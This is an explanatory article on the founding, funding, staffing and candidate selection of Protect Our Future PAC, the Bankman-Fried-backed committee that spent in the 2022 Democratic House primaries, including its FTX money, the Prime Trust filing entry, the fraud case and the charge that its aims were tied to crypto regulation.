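# How Protect Our Future PAC was founded, funded and run

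## Why and how the committee was set up in early 2022

Protect Our Future was an American political committee that spent money in the 2022 Democratic primaries for the US House of Representatives. It said it aimed to elect members who would prioritize pandemic prevention. Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $27 million of the roughly $28.5 million it raised. Michael Sadowsky, a political strategist and data scientist, ran it as president. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The committee still formally exists. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*, a running list of its filings, shows about $350,000 in the bank and no new donations in the 2026 election cycle.

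### Legal form and basic terms

Federal political committees report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A traditional political action committee, or PAC, may contribute to candidates, but it can take no more than $5,000 a year from any one person. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, but it may not contribute to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its spending, mostly on advertising and mail urging a vote for or against someone, is called independent expenditure.

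Protect Our Future was strictly a hybrid PAC, or Carey committee, although it and most reporters called it a super PAC. A hybrid PAC keeps a non-contribution account for unlimited independent spending and a second bank account, subject to the ordinary limits, for gifts to candidates. According to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC*, the committee had made no direct gifts to candidates by late July 2022, when most of its spending was over. The committee itself spent about $10.5 million on behalf of Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon. None of that money went to his campaign, although Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC* says the committee gave it to the campaign, and The Economist's *America's costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* calls it a donation to Flynn.

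The committee spent in primaries, where each party picks its nominee. In a safe seat, which one party is almost certain to win, the primary in effect chooses the member of Congress. For example, the Texas Tribune's *Cryptocurrency traders' super PACs back state Rep. Jasmine Crockett* (2022) described the Dallas seat that Crockett sought in early 2022 as securely Democratic, with nine Democrats competing to succeed a retiring incumbent. By May, every candidate the committee was backing ran in a safe Democratic seat, according to The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID*.

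### The lobbying campaign of 2021

The committee grew out of a failed lobbying campaign. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Gabe Bankman-Fried, Sam's younger brother and a former congressional aide, founded Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that pressed Congress to fund pandemic prevention. Sam supplied much of its money. The White House had included $30 billion for prevention in its $2.25 trillion American Jobs Plan, and the brothers wanted to preserve that funding as Democrats tried to fit their priorities into a $3.5 trillion budget bill.

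They used ordinary Washington methods. Jewish Insider's *The young crypto billionaire who wants to change political fundraising* (2021) reported a plan to spend at least $128,000 on television and digital advertisements around the capital. The group then bought more advertising in key states during the congressional recess and hired the lobbying firm Van Scoyoc, according to *Guarding Against Pandemics* (2021), its fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gabe Bankman-Fried met Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. He and Winter also warned in *Voters Support Investing in Pandemic Preparedness*, their memo on a July poll, that Democrats might strike the funding from their bill.

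The proposed funding still shrank. Around the time of the Schumer meeting, The Hill's *Schumer pressed on pandemic preparedness funding in meeting with advocate* reported that the $30 billion might fall to as little as $5 billion. Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion in Pandemic Preparedness*, a joint letter that Guarding Against Pandemics signed, asked the Senate for about half the original figure. Sam later said that "a couple billion dollars" had remained in the bill, which then failed because Senator Joe Manchin opposed it.

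The $30 billion for pandemic prevention was less than 1 percent of the bill, and nobody was campaigning against it. The American Prospect explained in 2021 that it might still be cut, because pandemic prevention had no popular constituency. When a bill has to fit under a fixed ceiling, legislators first cut items without defenders, however cost-effective they are, though some specialists hoped that the lack of a constituency would let the money pass unnoticed.

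Sam drew much the same lesson. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, he said there wasn't really a case against the funding, but the default was that nothing happens, "and so a draw is a loss". He said that once legislators sensed the bill might fail, they looked for things to cut, and it wasn't clear who would refuse to give up this funding.

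### From lobbying to elections

Theodore Schleifer gave the fullest account of what came next in a May 2022 story for the news outlet Puck, which Election Law Blog excerpted. After the bill failed, the brothers and their advisers settled on two plans. One was a California ballot measure to fund pandemic prevention, with $12 million from their lobbying group and $9.5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The other was to elect a few members of Congress who would put pandemic preparedness ahead of everything else. Early in 2022, Sam discussed the idea with Gabe and with Sadowsky, his political adviser, and decided to start his own super PAC.

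People who knew Sam put more emphasis on Gabe, telling The Hill that he had driven the committee's mission. Both accounts can be true if the plan was largely Gabe's and Sam decided to pay for it, but neither outlet documents such a division.

The turn to elections had also begun before the bill died. In October 2021, with the money still under negotiation, the *Guarding Against Pandemics* post asked readers to fund a PAC that would support "champions for pandemic preparedness" in Congress and in state and local office. This was a traditional PAC, subject to the $5,000 limit, so the post appealed for many modest donors. The limit held Sam's own contribution to $5,000, and the PAC had raised only $362,000 when the Los Angeles Times reported on it in 2022, in an article quoted by TaxProf Blog. (The newspaper called it a super PAC, but super PACs have no such limit.) A donor willing to spend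 tens of millions needed a committee that could accept unlimited contributions. That is probably why the brothers wanted a second committee, though this is an inference from the rules, and neither of them is on record as saying so.

Protect Our Future endorsed only Democrats, whereas the older committee, Guarding Against Pandemics, had promised to support officials of both parties.

Protect Our Future PAC filed its statement of organization with the FEC on 18 January 2022, according to ProPublica's list. Florida Politics' *Pandemic prevention PAC pledges $1M to support Maxwell Frost in CD 10* dates the founding to 2021, which does not match the filing. In its reports to the FEC, such as Protect Our Future PAC (2023), the committee listed a post office box in Phoenix, Arizona, as its address and Dacey Montoya as its treasurer.

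The committee launched publicly on 27 January and pledged to spend $10 million on Democratic primaries. On 10 February it announced five more endorsements and $1 million of spending for Crockett. It had already promised $2 million for Representative Lucy McBath in Georgia. On 11 February, 24 days after registering, it filed its first 24-hour notice, the form on which committees report large independent expenditures shortly before an election. It did not yet have to disclose its donors. By the time it endorsed Maxwell Frost in Florida, it had increased its pledge to $20 million across 20 races.

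### The stated mission and its wording

At the launch the committee described its purpose rather loosely. *FTX Founder Funded Phoenix-Based PAC That Helped Democrats in 2022* (D'Abrosca, 2022) reprints a statement in which Sadowsky looked back on two years of COVID-19 and called for "lawmakers in office who are focused on our future, not just our present". Politico, reporting on the launch, referred to lawmakers who play the long game "in areas like pandemic preparedness and planning". In its press release of 10 February, which survives in a transcription by a forum user, lpetrich, the committee promised to support candidates who take a long-term view on policy planning, "especially as it relates ...".

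The words "areas like" and "especially" both allow for other subjects. In April, Politico still identified the committee by its "long term view on policy planning", in a story that Election Law Blog quotes.

By the summer the committee was describing its aim more narrowly. It wrote on its website that it wanted to "help elect candidates who will be champions for pandemic prevention", using the word "champions" as Guarding Against Pandemics had the previous autumn. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told FactCheck.org that the "ultimate goal" was for those candidates to advance federal funding and policy proposals to prevent pandemics. In July, endorsing a county commissioner in Florida, Sadowsky promised The Floridian's readers "vocal advocates for pandemic prevention". The only trace of the original phrase was a line on the website about candidates with "their eyes on the future".

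Pandemics were the one concrete example from the first day, and nothing suggests that the committee dropped another cause later. By May, rival candidates were telling voters that a cryptocurrency billionaire was buying their district, and "policy planning" would have been a weak answer to that. This may be why the wording changed, but that is a guess.

In the longest passage quoted from the website, the committee argued that the country's leaders had failed to prepare for COVID-19, even though experts had predicted a pandemic for years. It said this failure had led to more than a million preventable American deaths and cost trillions of dollars. It also said that Washington was still underinvesting and that the next pandemic might be worse. The committee wanted this to be the last such devastation "in our lifetime, and our children's lifetimes".

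### From future generations to a House primary

The donor's interest in pandemics came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Its early favourites included mosquito nets and deworming pills, which are cheap and have benefits that researchers can measure. Longtermism, which became prominent in the movement later, is the view that protecting future generations, including from catastrophes, is a key moral priority of our time.

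The argument is roughly that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be trillions of them if humanity survives. A catastrophe that ended civilisation or permanently crippled it would therefore do far more harm than the deaths it caused directly, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. The catastrophes usually listed are nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence and biological threats. COVID-19 came nowhere near that scale, but Sam asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine the same virus with the fatality rate of SARS.

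The *Guarding Against Pandemics* post makes the case for influencing Congress using the movement's standard test for choosing a cause. It argues that the work was important because governments can spend far more on reducing biological risk than private donors could raise. The work was also neglected, because nobody had systematically used lobbying and donations to influence politicians on catastrophic pandemics. And it was tractable for the moment, while voters still remembered COVID-19.

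Sam's attitude to risk was another factor. He argued that a person who gambles a fortune for private benefit soon runs into diminishing returns, but that in doing good "more good is more good", so a donor should accept long odds if the possible benefit is large enough. He thought this applied especially well to politics. He conceded that people didn't really know what they were talking about there, but said that if they were forced to write down their guesses, the numbers would look "very compelling".

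A rough calculation shows what he may have had in mind. Protect Our Future raised about $28.5 million, and the brothers had asked Congress for $30 billion, about a thousand times as much. In dollar terms alone, the committee would pay for itself if it raised the chance of such an appropriation by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can tell whether it did. The *Guarding Against Pandemics* post admits that there may be "no useful way to measure" the effect of lobbying and campaign contributions, which is awkward for a movement that built its reputation on measurement. The Economist similarly called politics a gamble with less clear payoffs than mosquito nets.

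The brothers concluded from 2021 that the obstacle to pandemic funding was inertia rather than organised opposition. "The default for everything is inaction", Sam told Schleifer. They therefore thought a handful of House members would be worth the money, since a few who refused to let the item go might be enough to get it funded, without the votes needed to beat an organised opposition. Levine made a milder claim to The Hill, saying that champions and experts in Congress would "increase the chances" of legislation, including money for President Biden's pandemic plan.

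This is a reasonable account of how small items get cut from large bills, but it fits the end of the 2021 bill less well. A senator blocked the whole bill, and a few more committed Democrats in the House would not have changed his vote. The theory works best for a bill that will pass anyway but has to be cut down first.

### Was it a "longtermist" committee?

Whether to call the committee longtermist depends on whose words one uses. The words "longtermism" and "longtermist" do not appear in the February press release, the statements by Sadowsky and Levine, or the website passages quoted by FactCheck.org, D'Abrosca, Fox Business and the Los Angeles Times. None of these mentions any risk besides pandemics. The website passages are excerpts, so the words may have appeared elsewhere on the site. The closest known wording from the committee is "a long term view on policy planning", which most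 politicians would claim to take. The time horizon on the website was the lifetime of the reader's children.

In February 2022, the month he first gave to the committee, its donor, Sam, told 80,000 Hours in a recorded interview that "the longtermist-oriented pieces are the most important pieces" of his philanthropy. He said lobbying for pandemic preparedness was probably what he had given most to so far. He also suspected that a country's general political climate could have effects lasting into the far future, which would be a longtermist reason to spend on elections regardless of the candidates' views on pandemics. The committee is not on record as giving voters that reason.

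Reporters linked Flynn's campaign to effective altruism and longtermism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* called Flynn effective altruism's first political candidate. It described economic growth and preparedness for pandemics and other disasters, both prominent in his platform, as pillars of longtermism. The Economist treated the Oregon race as the movement's attempt to enter Washington. These descriptions are fair to Flynn and the man paying for his advertisements, but they are less reliable as accounts of the committee's programme, because the case for spending $30 billion to avoid repeating a disaster that had just cost trillions does not depend on any premise about people who are not yet born.

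## Where the money came from

Two FTX executives supplied nearly all the money Protect Our Future spent. Sam Bankman-Fried gave $27 million in four payments between February and June 2022, and Nishad Singh, the exchange's director of engineering, gave another $1 million. Protect Our Future PAC's year-end filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2023), lists total receipts of $28,530,613.38 for 2022.

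### The receipts, gift by gift

| Date in 2022 | Source | Amount | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | David Eth (two gifts of $5,000) | $10,000 | under 0.1% |
| 4 February | Sam Bankman-Fried | $9,000,000 | 31.5% |
| 4 February | Nishad Singh | $1,000,000 | 3.5% |
| 10 February, 17 March | Two Everytown gun-safety groups (polling) | $55,500 | 0.2% |
| 15 March | Sam Bankman-Fried | $4,000,000 | 14.0% |
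| 14 April | Sam Bankman-Fried | $10,000,000 | 35.1% |
| April and May | Refunds from suppliers | $122,818.56 | 0.4% |
| 13 June | Sam Bankman-Fried | $4,000,000 | 14.0% |
| August to November | Unidentified, probably refunds | $342,294.82 | 1.2% |

Bankman-Fried gave 94.6 percent of the committee's total receipts, and he and Singh together gave 98.1 percent. Those percentages slightly understate their share of the funding, because the FEC's forms count a refund from a supplier as a receipt. Of the $28,065,500 in donations from known donors, Bankman-Fried gave 96.2 percent, and he and Singh together gave 99.8 percent.

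The first-quarter filing, Protect Our Future PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022), shows how little came from outside FTX. David Eth, who gave his occupation as founder of PenguinParty.Eth, put $5,000 into each of the committee's two accounts a day before the first FTX money arrived. He is the only person outside FTX known to have given cash. The committee could have made contributions to candidates from one of those accounts, which received no other donations all year. The two Everytown groups donated polling worth $11,000 in February and $44,500 in March. Committees must report such in-kind gifts at their value. The filing does not show which races the polls covered.

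Bankman-Fried's running total confirms the $10 million gift. It was $13 million at the end of March. Protect Our Future PAC's June filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022), puts it at $27 million after his gift of $4 million on 13 June, so he gave another $10 million in between. That money must have come in April, because the committee received only $31,348.56 in all of May.

The same running total puts Bankman-Fried's gifts at $27 million by 30 June, $4 million more than the commonly cited $23 million. His first three gifts add up to $23 million, so that figure was correct until 12 June.

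That leaves $465,113.38 that did not come from any known donor. The filings show that part of it was refunds. Apart from Bankman-Fried's $10 million, the committee took in $91,470 in April and $31,348.56 in May. Together, these equal the $122,818.56 it reported in June as refunds and rebates for the year so far.

The other $342,294.82 is less certain because the year-end filing includes it on a line that combines refunds with unlimited donations. It was probably refunds too, perhaps for advertising that never ran. These receipts came in odd amounts, whereas the cash donors had all given round sums, and $293,589.53 arrived in September, after the committee had filed its last notice of a large independent expenditure on 19 August.

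Bankman-Fried gave the committee more money as its funds ran low. It had announced its $10 million pledge eight days before any FTX money arrived, and its first filing shows $40,714.29 in payments to consultants before its first receipt of any kind. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future PAC* gives the committee's balance at each report. The committee finished March with $6.1 million and spent $9.0 million in April, so it would have run out of money that month without his gift of 14 April. It entered June with $3.0 million and spent $6.5 million by the end of August, and his gift of 13 June covered the difference.

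### The Prime Trust entry

At first, voters could not look up where the committee's money came from. Its first donor report was due on 15 April, about six weeks after the Texas primary of 1 March, in which it had backed Jasmine Crockett.

When the committee first filed that report, it listed the donor of $14 million as Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held money and digital assets for clients in the cryptocurrency business. It named Bankman-Fried and Singh only after Politico asked about the entry. The committee filed amended reports on 19 and 20 April, and the 20 April version splits the $14 million into contributions of $9 million and $4 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Singh. Total receipts are $14,065,500 in every version.

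In the amended report, the three FTX gifts have transaction numbers about 30,000 higher than the entries for Eth and Everytown, even though one of the Everytown polls arrived two days after the last FTX gift. The higher numbers are what one would expect if somebody had re-entered the FTX gifts after the rest of the report was finished. Each gift also carries the note "US Citizenship Confirmed". The two men who gave them had listed an office address in Nassau, in the Bahamas, and US law bars most foreign nationals from giving to political committees.

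Federal law requires a committee to report the name, address, occupation and employer of each person who gives it more than $200 in a year. It also forbids anyone to give in another person's name, and forbids committees to knowingly accept such gifts. A custodian like Prime Trust holds its clients' money and moves it on their instructions, so the client is the donor. The custodian's name on a transfer doesn't identify the donor, just as a bank's name on a cheque doesn't identify who wrote it. The 15 April report was wrong on this point, whatever the reason.

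Listing the trust company as the donor was still different from using a straw donor, a person who gives someone else's money in their own name. A straw donor hides the real source because the name on the form looks plausible and nobody asks further. When a trust company appears to have given $14 million to a pandemic committee, people immediately ask whose money it was, and here the committee answered within days. Someone may have mistakenly copied the sender's name from the bank record, which would explain all of this. But nobody has shown that this happened, and the names came out because a reporter asked.

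That spring the committee switched from quarterly to monthly reports, which delayed news of the next gift. A quarterly filer spending money on a primary generally has to report again shortly before the vote, but a monthly filer does not. So the committee first reported April's receipts, including Bankman-Fried's $10 million, on 20 May, three days after the Oregon primary. By then everyone following the race knew who the donor was, so the delay mostly concealed how much more he had given.

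The committee's file contains no FEC ruling on the Prime Trust entry, although the agency publishes its enforcement cases separately. The file does contain two requests for additional information, dated 2 August and 31 October 2022, in which FEC staff asked the committee to explain or correct its reports for May and August. Neither concerned the report that had named Prime Trust. Two weeks after the first request, the committee amended all four of its reports for the first half of the year, again without changing any total.

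### FTX customers and the criminal case

The corrected report named the donors but not the source of their money. FTX's customers deposited funds to trade cryptocurrency, and Bankman-Fried assured them the funds were safe. He moved the money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he controlled, and spent much of it.

A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following year. Peter Easton, an accounting professor who testified for the prosecution, traced FTX customer deposits to several kinds of spending, including political contributions.

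The Second Circuit appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026 in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, Judge Barrington Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried had treated the exchange as a "personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on property, investments and political donations.

That finding covers political contributions as a class and doesn't trace the four gifts to Protect Our Future individually. Brave New Coin, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that investigators had linked most of his more than $70 million in gifts for the 2022 elections to misappropriated customer assets. Protect Our Future was one of the largest recipients, and nothing suggests that he funded it from a separate, clean source, so it is reasonable to think that customer money paid for much of the committee's work. In principle, its $27 million could still have come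 from other money, and calculating an exact share would require bank records for each transfer.

Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. If so, he had made the gifts with money he could cover. The appeals court held that this was no defence, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) explains. Customers were defrauded as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". By the same logic, any contribution he made with customer deposits was spending the proceeds of fraud, even if FTX could have survived the loss at the time.

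In December 2022, prosecutors had also charged him with conspiring to make illegal campaign contributions, including contributions in other people's names. The Bahamas had not agreed to that charge when it extradited him, and prosecutors withdrew it in July 2023. They still alleged, as part of the fraud case, that he had used customer money for political spending. After the conviction, they announced that they would not hold a second trial on the remaining charges, so no jury has decided whether he broke campaign-finance law.

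In the alleged straw-donor scheme, Bankman-Fried's colleagues made gifts in their own names with money from Alameda. Singh was the named donor for many gifts to Democrats and liberal groups, and Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, for gifts to Republicans. The $27 million for Protect Our Future was different because the committee's corrected report named Bankman-Fried himself as the donor. The problem with those gifts was where he got the money.

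It is harder to tell whether Singh's $1 million was part of a straw-donor scheme. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 to fraud and conspiracy charges, including conspiracy to make unlawful political contributions, and testified against Bankman-Fried. Kaplan spared him prison in October 2024 because of his cooperation. His plea shows that he took part in a straw-donor scheme, but not that every donation in his name was part of it.

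Singh's $1 million gift resembles the scheme. He made it on the same day as Bankman-Fried's first $9 million, from the same office address and through the same custodian. Given the plea, a straw donation seems the more likely explanation, though a wealthy employee who shared his employer's politics might have given his own money in the same way. No finding specific to this gift is publicly known.

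Bankman-Fried applied to President Trump for a pardon in June 2026. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his fraud conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. News coverage up to early December reports no decision by the Court.

### Leftover cash and repayment

Protect Our Future had $334,467.62 left at the end of 2022, and most of that money appears to have stayed in its account. ProPublica's page for the next election cycle, *Protect Our Future PAC*, shows spending of about $10 in most months, probably on bank fees, and a few larger amounts. The most the committee spent in any reporting period was $4,510. It received another $37,891.48 in April 2023, perhaps as a late refund, so its balance had risen to $350,196.35 by the end of 2024.

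Other recipients of FTX money were by then under pressure to return it, partly from the bankrupt company's estate, which collects assets to pay customers and other creditors. In February 2023 the estate sent confidential letters asking politicians and political groups to return their contributions, Fortune (2023) reported. The estate's lawyers estimated that FTX and its staff had contributed $93 million. If that estimate includes everything the two executives gave to Protect Our Future, the committee had received about 30 percent of the total.

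The other was the Justice Department, which wanted recipients to forfeit the money as proceeds of the fraud. DigitalMoneyBox's *U.S. Government Intensifies Efforts to Recover $13M in Political Contributions* reports that Kaplan gave prosecutors until 15 January 2025 to negotiate with committees that had taken donations from Bankman-Fried and Singh.

Many of the larger groups eventually paid. More than a dozen, mostly aligned with Democrats, reached agreements in November 2024, according to NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins’ Tainted Contributions*. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for Democratic House candidates, gave the US Marshals $6 million that month. Future Forward, which had supported Kamala Harris for president, returned $3.35 million to the estate's recovery trust in February 2025, more than two years after the fraud was exposed, as Shaw (2025)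 noted in *Dem Super PACs Refund FTX Money Under DOJ Pressure*.

Protect Our Future is not among the groups that NOTUS lists, and its filings all but rule out a substantial repayment before mid-2025. A committee has to report money it gives back as spending, and Protect Our Future's spending in those years was far too small to include such a repayment. Women Vote, the super PAC arm of EMILYs List, is returning $2.25 million it received from Singh, and its federal filings showed NOTUS that it still owed $650,000. A similar instalment agreement would probably have appeared in Protect Our Future's filings too, but the PAC reported no debts.

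The estate or the prosecutors may have decided that the committee was not worth pursuing. Protect Our Future had stopped raising money and had spent nearly all it had, while the groups that paid were still raising money and could settle out of new donations. The committee's entire balance would return only about 1.25 percent of the $28 million it received from the two executives. The committee may also be holding the cash in case somebody claims it, but it has given no public explanation.

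ProPublica's page for the 2026 cycle, *Protect Our Future PAC*, lists the committee's latest balance as $350,114.35 on 30 June. The year must be 2025, because ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac FEB MONTHLY Filings* dates the cycle's first report to February 2025, and by 30 June the committee had spent only $82 since the cycle began, about what it would pay in bank fees over six months. The committee was still open then, but these filings do not show whether it still held the money in 2026.

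## Who ran it and how it chose candidates

Michael Sadowsky headed Protect Our Future, but the selection of candidates began at Guarding Against Pandemics, Gabe Bankman-Fried's advocacy group. No public document shows who had final authority over spending, which made it harder for the committee to answer critics who thought its real concern was cryptocurrency.

### Sadowsky and the people around him

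Sadowsky and Gabe had been colleagues at Civis Analytics, a Democratic data firm. LittleSis, a database of ties between influential people and organisations, lists Sadowsky's Civis connection in its entry *Protect Our Future PAC*. He then worked as a strategist for Guarding Against Pandemics, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC*. He was also Sam's political adviser.

FactCheck.org, Politico and NBC News give his title as president. Gabe's title at Guarding Against Pandemics was executive director, as Lee Harris reported for The American Prospect.

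Sadowsky said little in public about strategy beyond what was in the press releases. After the committee's defeat in Oregon in May 2022, he said it would be "eagerly looking for more champions" (NBC News, *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*). He is not on record explaining why one endorsed candidate got $2 million of advertising and another got none.

His own donations mostly match the endorsements. LittleSis lists gifts from him to Carrick Flynn, Becca Balint, Nikki Budzinski and Ritchie Torres, and to Guarding Against Pandemics' older PAC. He also gave to Molly Gray, who ran against Balint in Vermont, though that gift may have come before the endorsement.

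Dacey Montoya, the treasurer, signed the committee's reports and certified, under penalty of perjury, that it had not coordinated its independent spending with any candidate. Nothing suggests that she helped choose candidates. She was also treasurer of Opportunity for Tomorrow, a smaller super PAC that had the same address and was funded by Sam alone. Compliance specialists often serve several committees, so that overlap is weak evidence of who made decisions.

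Mike Levine, a California political strategist according to The Hill, did most of the public explaining. In July 2022, The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* called him a spokesman for Bankman-Fried and quoted him on the strategy of both the committee and Guarding Against Pandemics. Whether he was speaking for the committee, the advocacy group or Bankman-Fried is therefore not always clear.

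Sean McElwee, who founded the left-wing polling firm Data for Progress, held no office in the committee, but NBC News reported that he advised the people running it. The committee also paid his firm for polling. New York magazine describes him as something of a political lieutenant to Sam Bankman-Fried, advising him on where to send his money. Data for Progress fired McElwee in December 2022 after an allegation that he had pressed an employee to act as a straw donor. His lawyer called the allegation "categorically false".

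### The paid firms

In its first quarter the committee had no payroll and bought its services from consultants. Protect Our Future PAC's report for January to March 2022 itemises these operating payments:

| Firm | Service | Paid, January to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| BerlinRosen | Communications | $60,714.29 |
| David Binder Research | Polling | $31,000 |
| My Hometown | Strategic planning | $15,000 |
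| The Money Wheel | Compliance | $14,000 |
| Person 2 Person Solutions | Management consulting | $7,500 |
| Prestige World Wide | Website | $2,500 |

Together they make up less than 2 percent of the committee's spending that quarter. Nearly all the rest went on campaigning. Screen Strategies Media bought the television, radio and digital advertising, and PFB Media produced some of the advertisements. Resonance Campaigns supplied mail and yard signs, and Chism Strategies telephoned voters. LittleSis also links the committee to the Mellman Group, another pollster, and to the consultancy Global Strategy Group.

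The report lists no payment to Sadowsky by name. He may have worked unpaid, been paid by another source, or been paid through one of the consultancies.

### From questionnaire to advertising

NBC News reported that campaign-finance law required the brothers to work together through a "somewhat convoluted process". Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that could lobby, vetted and endorsed candidates from both parties. Protect Our Future then ran campaigns supporting some of the endorsed Democrats.

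Keeping the interviews in one organisation and the advertising in another lowers a legal risk. A group that spends independently may ask candidates about their policy positions, but if it discusses their campaign plans or needs with them, its advertising can become an illegal contribution.

Candidates first answered six yes-or-no questions, including one about spending $65.3 billion over ten years, the cost of the White House's pandemic plan. After a short interview, Guarding Against Pandemics decided whether to endorse them.

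A Democrat could easily pass the questionnaire, since supporting a Democratic president's plan carried no political risk, and in a crowded primary several rivals could presumably have passed. The stated aim was to find the few candidates who would put pandemic spending ahead of everything else. The questionnaire could screen out those who opposed the spending, but it could hardly identify those few. The PAC must have used something else to choose between candidates who gave the same answers.

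Protect Our Future then decided how to spend its money. Levine told FactCheck.org that it took the endorsements "into account" and allocated resources however it thought would best help its champions win. The committee never published criteria for these decisions, though its spending on pollsters suggests that a candidate's chances mattered.

This last stage could move quickly, as it did in Jasmine Crockett's race in Dallas. The committee received its first FTX money on 4 February 2022. On 8 February it committed nearly $1 million to television and radio time for her, according to its first-quarter report. It announced its support on 10 February, and the radio advertisements began on 11 February. Crockett told The Texas Tribune that the group's focus especially excited her because pandemic preparedness was "something that I have been talking about a lot" in her campaign.

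Levine gave The Intercept another reason for backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. The spending would show other politicians that supporting pandemic prevention could "help them build a coalition of political allies" for future campaigns. On this view, the committee was spending partly to build a reputation for helping politicians who supported its cause, so backing an incumbent with a safe seat could be as useful as backing a newcomer with expertise.

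Sam's part in these choices is less clear. Puck reported, in the story that Election Law Blog excerpts, that he had never met Flynn, the candidate the committee spent the most on, so he evidently didn't screen everyone himself. But the committee depended on his repeated gifts, and he could have stopped any plan he disliked by declining to pay for it. There is no record of whether he ever approved or rejected a particular candidate.

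### How many candidates it backed

Published counts range from nine to 27, mostly because they measure different things at different dates. NBC News counted nine races with spending in mid-May 2022. Roll Call's *Crypto-linked super PACs boost spending on primary races* (2022) put the figure at 11 by 14 June, and a later count reached 17 primaries. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* shows that the committee was still buying advertisements for Josh Lafazan in New York on 19 August, so any count from early summer is too low.

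The larger figures count endorsements, and the PAC did not advertise for every candidate it endorsed. Puck reported 20 endorsed candidates in May, when the PAC had spent money on only nine races. The list of 27 dates from after the elections and includes candidates for offices outside the House, such as Peter Welch, who ran for the Senate, and Antonio Delgado, New York's lieutenant governor.

Even that list is uncertain. The Block's *Win some, lose some* (2022) says the committee also endorsed Alex Bores, a candidate for the New York State Assembly, but he isn't on the list. Torres is on it, although some reports credit his endorsement to Guarding Against Pandemics. Reporters and candidates often treated the two groups as one, which was understandable because they shared a donor, a spokesman and a cause.

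### The charge that the real aim was crypto regulation

In 2022 Congress was considering who should regulate cryptocurrency. The industry, including Sam, preferred the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to the Securities and Exchange Commission. He told the Washington Post he was "really excited" about a bill that would give the CFTC the job. Roll Call counted Protect Our Future among the "crypto-linked" super PACs, which had spent $31.2 million by mid-June. Protect Our Future accounted for $19.8 million of that.

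Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, told The Intercept that a donor making such an investment might try to "cultivate some allies who are likely to land in Congress" and who may later look kindly on his preferred regulation. This theory fits the committee's preference for safe seats, and it doesn't require anyone to mention cryptocurrency during the campaign. Max Berger, a progressive strategist and former ally of McElwee, told New York magazine that McElwee was running a strategy "designed to shield crypto from government oversight".

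Prosecutors later made a similar allegation about Sam's political giving as a whole. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* quotes their claim that he had steered illegal contributions to both parties "to try to purchase influence over cryptocurrency regulation". The campaign-finance charge never reached a jury.

Some endorsements look awkward because of the candidates' ties to cryptocurrency. When The Intercept asked why the group supported Torres, Levine listed Torres's work on vaccines, protective equipment and testing, but left out his outspoken support for cryptocurrency. New York magazine reported that nearly all of the committee's help for Maxwell Frost, in Florida, came after he announced a cryptocurrency advisory council. McElwee sat on that council despite having no professional experience in the field. The timing is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, because Frost's primary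 was in late August and super PACs usually spend close to the vote.

After FTX collapsed, one critic went through the list of 27 and linked 16 of them, or 59 percent, to cryptocurrency. Torres, Frost, Lafazan, Robert Garcia and Sydney Kamlager had all publicly promoted it. Other entries are much weaker:

- Delgado counts because he had sat on the House subcommittee that oversees the CFTC, but he had left Congress for state office and could no longer vote on federal rules.
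- Welch counts for co-sponsoring a bill that included a study of blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Morgan McGarvey, who voted in Kentucky for a working group on the same subject, does not.
- Chuy García of Illinois appears with $232,000 of crypto-industry spending that in fact supported Robert Garcia of California. He did sit on the House Financial Services Committee, though.

A bigger problem is that the tally has no comparison group. If half of all similar Democrats met such loose criteria, 13 or 14 of any 27 would qualify by chance, and 16 would be unremarkable. A better test would apply the same criteria to the candidates' defeated rivals, but nobody seems to have done this.

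The only critic of cryptocurrency on the list, Robert Menendez of New Jersey, seems to be there by mistake, with the record of his father, the senator. But Guarding Against Pandemics did endorse Carlina Rivera, a New York City councilwoman who opposed cryptocurrency mining. When her campaign warned McElwee that she would probably have to talk about it, he replied that she could be as critical as she liked and "it's probably better that you are", a staff member told New York magazine. This is evidence against a pro-crypto test for endorsements, although an adviser who wanted to hide such a test might have said the same thing.

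The brothers denied the charge. Gabe told NBC News that if this was "a weird crypto play", nobody had told him, and that stopping the next pandemic was his only goal. He spoke only for himself, so his denial could be sincere even if Sam had other reasons. Candidates who described the selection process said only pandemics had come up. They had an interest in saying so, but their accounts match the questionnaire.

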